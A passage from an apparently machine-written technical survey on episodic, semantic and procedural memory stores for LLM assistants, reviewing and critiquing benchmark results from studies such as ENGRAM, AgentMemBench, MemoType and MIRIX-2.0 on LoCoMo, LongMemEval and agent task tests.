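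Still, this is a real use for a procedural store. An assistant could learn from a user's corrections that she always wants detailed summaries, so she wouldn't have to ask each time. A new rule can fix a mistake that affects every answer, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as the date of a cooking show. The same method failed on LoCoMo, where the prompt already asked for the right kind of answer and the remaining errors had many causes.

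### Testing each store alone

In *ENGRAM*, Patel and Patel (2025) tested a design closer to the three stores psychologists describe. For each message, a router (a step that decides where to save or look for something) chooses one or more of the stores. The episodic store holds a title, a short summary and a date, the semantic store holds a dated fact, and the procedural store holds instructions or workflows. When a question arrives, the program searches each store by cosine similarity and merges the results.

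GPT-4o mini answered LoCoMo's questions and an LLM judge marked the answers:

| What the model could draw on | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Episodic store only | 66.60 |
| Semantic store only | 61.56 |
| Procedural store only | 55.06 |
| All three | 77.55 |
| One store without types | 46.56 |
| Two raw chunks of 256 tokens | 60.45 |
| Full conversation | 72.60 |

The first three rows are in the order one would expect for questions about conversations, but the procedural store's score is suspiciously high. LoCoMo's speakers are friends talking about their lives, and few of the questions are about how to do something. Since the procedural store alone was enough for 55% of the answers, the router was probably putting many ordinary events and facts there as well as instructions.

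The untyped store's result is even stranger, because it covered every message yet scored lower than the procedural store alone and lower than two raw chunks of text. Patel and Patel take the 31-point gap between it and the full system as evidence for separating memories by type. The gap seems at least as likely to come from a fault in the untyped version or a difference in what it saved.

A smaller test found that the episodic and semantic stores mostly overlap. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which describes a system of digital twins, removed one store at a time on 300 LoCoMo items. Qwen-3.6-Max scored 0.641 with everything, 0.618 without the episodic store, 0.631 without the semantic store and 0.429 with no memory at all. Removing each store separately cost little compared with removing all memory:

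$$(0.641 - 0.618) + (0.641 - 0.631) = 0.033, \qquad 0.641 - 0.429 = 0.212$$

Most of the remaining 0.179 probably comes from information that either store could supply, though the system's working memory may account for some of it. If both stores record the user's diet, for example, the system can still answer questions about it after one copy is deleted. Removing a store can therefore make it look less useful than testing it alone does.

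The episodic store also mattered slightly more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.4 did about as well with one store as with both. With 300 items and gaps this small, the ranking of the two stores is uncertain even for the models that showed a difference.

### AgentMemBench and the right session

Cherif compared ways of keeping a conversation, not types of memory. AgentMemBench has 491 questions, of which 200 come from LoCoMo. The other two sources are MultiDoc2Dial, with dialogues about government documents, and MSC, with chats between people who have assigned personas. These are the LoCoMo results:

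| Method | Recall@5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 16 turns | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Latest turns, plus web results | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Graph of people and things | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Summaries, plus the latest turns | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| Dense retrieval of all turns | 0.573 | 0.112 |

Of the five methods, only dense retrieval of an event record found the right session with any regularity. Using the latest turns failed, as expected.

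The near-zero score for summaries is harder to explain. A more likely cause than Cherif's explanation, that compression loses the needed detail, is that the program didn't rank the summaries by their relevance to the question. Recall here depends on whether an item comes from the right session, and each summary counts as coming from the sessions it covers, so a summary from the right session would count even if it left out the answer.

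The graph's failure may also be specific to one design. The graph picked out names with a small language-processing tool that works poorly on informal chat. On the same questions, a graph method modelled on the published system HippoRAG reached a recall of 0.370, and a method modelled on MemGPT reached 0.560. The MemGPT version searches old messages by embedding, so it is close to dense retrieval.

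On the two tests with shorter histories, dense retrieval still had the best recall, but the five methods' F1 scores were within 0.02 of each other. A four-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B, an old and small model, answered the questions and judged whether the answers were faithful to the evidence. A current model would probably use the retrieved evidence better, so the results are more informative about finding evidence than about answering.

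Cherif also wrote a rule that picks a method from simple features of the conversations, such as the number of sessions. The rule picked dense retrieval for LoCoMo but the latest turns for the other two datasets, where dense retrieval had found more. Always using dense retrieval would have been simpler and had better recall.

### Matching the search to the type of memory

A router might do more good inside a single search. In *Memory Type Varies*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe MemoType, which sorts conversation turns into episodic, personal semantic and general semantic types. "I eat fish now" is personal semantic, "grilled sardines are popular in Lisbon" is general semantic, and "I'm vegetarian, and I'm planning a trip to Lisbon" is both personal semantic and episodic. The system has no procedural type because the researchers argue that people can't put procedural memory into words,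 although an assistant's saved procedures already consist of words or code.

Questions are harder to sort than memories because they're short. The system therefore has a model invent five memories that might answer the question. For the September restaurant request, these could include "The user likes Italian food" and "The user booked a table for Friday". A small trained model labels them, and the program searches only the types that appear among the five labels. Each type has its own search method:

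- For episodic memories, the program compares time, people, place and event separately and adds the similarities to that of the whole text.
- For personal facts, a model writes questions that each memory could answer, such as "What does the user eat?", and the program compares the new question with those.
- For general knowledge, the program searches with the original question and an invented answer, then merges the rankings.

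Wen and colleagues first tested the filter without the special search methods. PerLTQA, the last row, is a test built around artificial personas.

| Test | Recall@1 without filter | Recall@1 with filter | Recall@10 without filter | Recall@10 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, shorter version | 43.40 | 50.21 | 94.26 | 92.34 |
| LongMemEval, longer version | 32.77 | 37.45 | 80.34 | 80.64 |
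| LoCoMo | 20.75 | 25.13 | 53.93 | 59.47 |
| PerLTQA | 55.32 | 61.98 | 92.35 | 93.80 |

The filter discards about half of the memories, so the right one comes first more often. But with ten items, the gain almost disappears on the longer LongMemEval histories and becomes a small loss on the shorter ones. The filter must sometimes discard a memory that an ordinary search would have found. Strong models can read ten items or more, so the last two columns matter more for them.

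The router makes most of its mistakes on personal memories, which it labels correctly 82.65% of the time, compared with 98.80% for episodic ones. Personal facts, such as the user's diet, are the most important ones for an assistant to include in a search.

The full system, which uses a different search for each type, had a recall@1 of 59.15 on the shorter LongMemEval histories, compared with 53.91 for the best version that used one method for everything. It also led by about five points on LoCoMo and six on PerLTQA. If the single-method versions searched without the filter, the filter alone could explain most of that lead.

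Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that one search method can't suit every type. If there are $C$ types, and $\delta$ is the smallest separation between the average directions of their embeddings, then the average similarity between questions and memories has an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(q, m)] \le 1 - \frac{(C-1)\,\delta}{2C}$$

With three types and $\delta = 0.3$, the limit is 0.9. But the average is taken over questions and memories drawn independently, so almost all the pairs are unrelated, and a good search should give those a low similarity anyway. The formula doesn't limit how often the right memory ranks first, so the case for type-specific search depends on the experiments.

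Those experiments used GPT-4o mini to answer the questions. On the shorter LongMemEval histories, the model read only three turns per question and scored 56.8%, compared with 47.0% for A-Mem, the next best. Tang and colleagues got 67.2% from the same model by giving it ten pieces of raw text. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and embeddings, but reading a few more items may help more than sorting memories by type.

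The low reported cost is also uncertain. The researchers count paid model calls only for episodic turns, and report $3.77 for the longer LongMemEval histories, compared with $936.90 for A-Mem. Writing questions for every personal memory also takes model calls, but the count appears to leave them out.

### Six stores in one assistant

Some systems use all three types of store together. *MIRIX* (2025) describes one that has episodic, semantic and procedural stores, plus three others, which hold core information that the model always sees, documents the user is working with, and sensitive details such as passwords.

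*MIRIX-2.0* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the six stores and adds a graph that indexes the episodic and semantic ones. A manager selects which stores each message should update, and each store has its own model-driven agent that writes to it. A background process later merges duplicate names in the graph, such as "steel bottle" and "stainless steel bottle", without changing the stored records.

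With GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 85.7% with ordinary search to 88.4% with the graph, and to 91.4% when merging was added. On the shorter LongMemEval histories, the same two changes raised accuracy from 58.8% to 70.0% and then to 72.6%. These gains come from better indexing. The researchers didn't remove the stores one at a time, and they say they haven't measured what the six separate writers contribute.

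They did test the procedural store, but on tasks instead of questions about conversations. After each practice session, a model judged the outcome and wrote down lessons, and another step turned these into skills. The agents then faced new tasks with the skills frozen. These are the average success rates over three runs with GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model:

| Memory | Household game (ALFWorld) | Online shop (WebShop) |
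|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 31.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 66.9% | 25.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| MIRIX-2.0 | 76.4% | 37.4% |

Procedures can therefore still help a current model, though ReasoningBank lowered the model's scores on both tests. MIRIX-2.0's household scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across the three runs, so its small lead over Agent Workflow Memory is weak evidence that it works better.

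The skills also helped with some chores and hurt with others. Success at heating objects rose from 47.8% to 73.9%, and at cleaning them from 60.2% to 74.2%. The agent did worse than without memory on three other kinds of household task. Huang and colleagues suggest that a stored routine helps when the model lacks the right steps and can interfere when it already has them.

*Harness the Memory* (2026) also separates recalling a user's history from acting on a task, and compares ways of storing memory on both. None was best for every ability. Combining a graph with a search of text chunks worked best on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but that result doesn't carry over to household chores or coding.

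### Which store for which job

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) says that procedural memory mostly serves the agent's own tasks, while episodic and semantic memory serve both those tasks and the user. An assistant can need several stores for one request. To book a restaurant, it might use a fact about the user's diet, a record of her last complaint and a procedure for checking opening hours.

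The ratings in the table are judgements about how well the experiments in this section and the earlier ones support using each store for each of the main jobs.

| Job across sessions | Store | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about what someone said or did | Event record, with the original text | Strong. Many comparisons agree, though almost all use artificial conversations. |
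| Say when something happened or what was true before | Event record with dates | Moderate. Dated events helped GPT-4o much more than Claude Opus 4.6. |
| Respect a preference the user doesn't mention | Semantic store, as a short profile in every prompt | Weak. The reasoning is sound, but LongMemEval has only 30 such questions, and few tests isolate the profile. |
| Keep up with facts that change | Semantic store that keeps old values, linked to an event record | Moderate. Tests show that overwriting loses history, but they use short, artificial histories. |
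| Combine facts from many sessions | Semantic store together with an event record | Mixed. Extracted facts helped in LongMemEval's own tests and did much worse than raw text in a later one. |
| Do better at tasks with a checkable result | Attempt records | Moderate to strong with reliable marks. Storing unchecked attempts can make an agent worse. |
| Do better at answering questions about conversations | Attempt records | Weak. The main evidence is one study of older models that had the correct answers. |
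| Do specialised work | Procedural store, written by people | Fairly strong. The gain was large across 18 set-ups, on tasks where skills made a difference. |
| Reuse steps the model wrote itself | Procedural store, written by the model | Mixed. Results range from clear gains to clear losses, even on recent models. |
| Adopt a user's preferred style or format | Procedural store, as a rewritten prompt | Weak. The QMSum gains fit this use, but they came from reference summaries, not from users. |
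| Admit that the history holds no answer | No clear choice | Weak. Attempt records helped one model out of three, and retrieval often brings back misleading text. |
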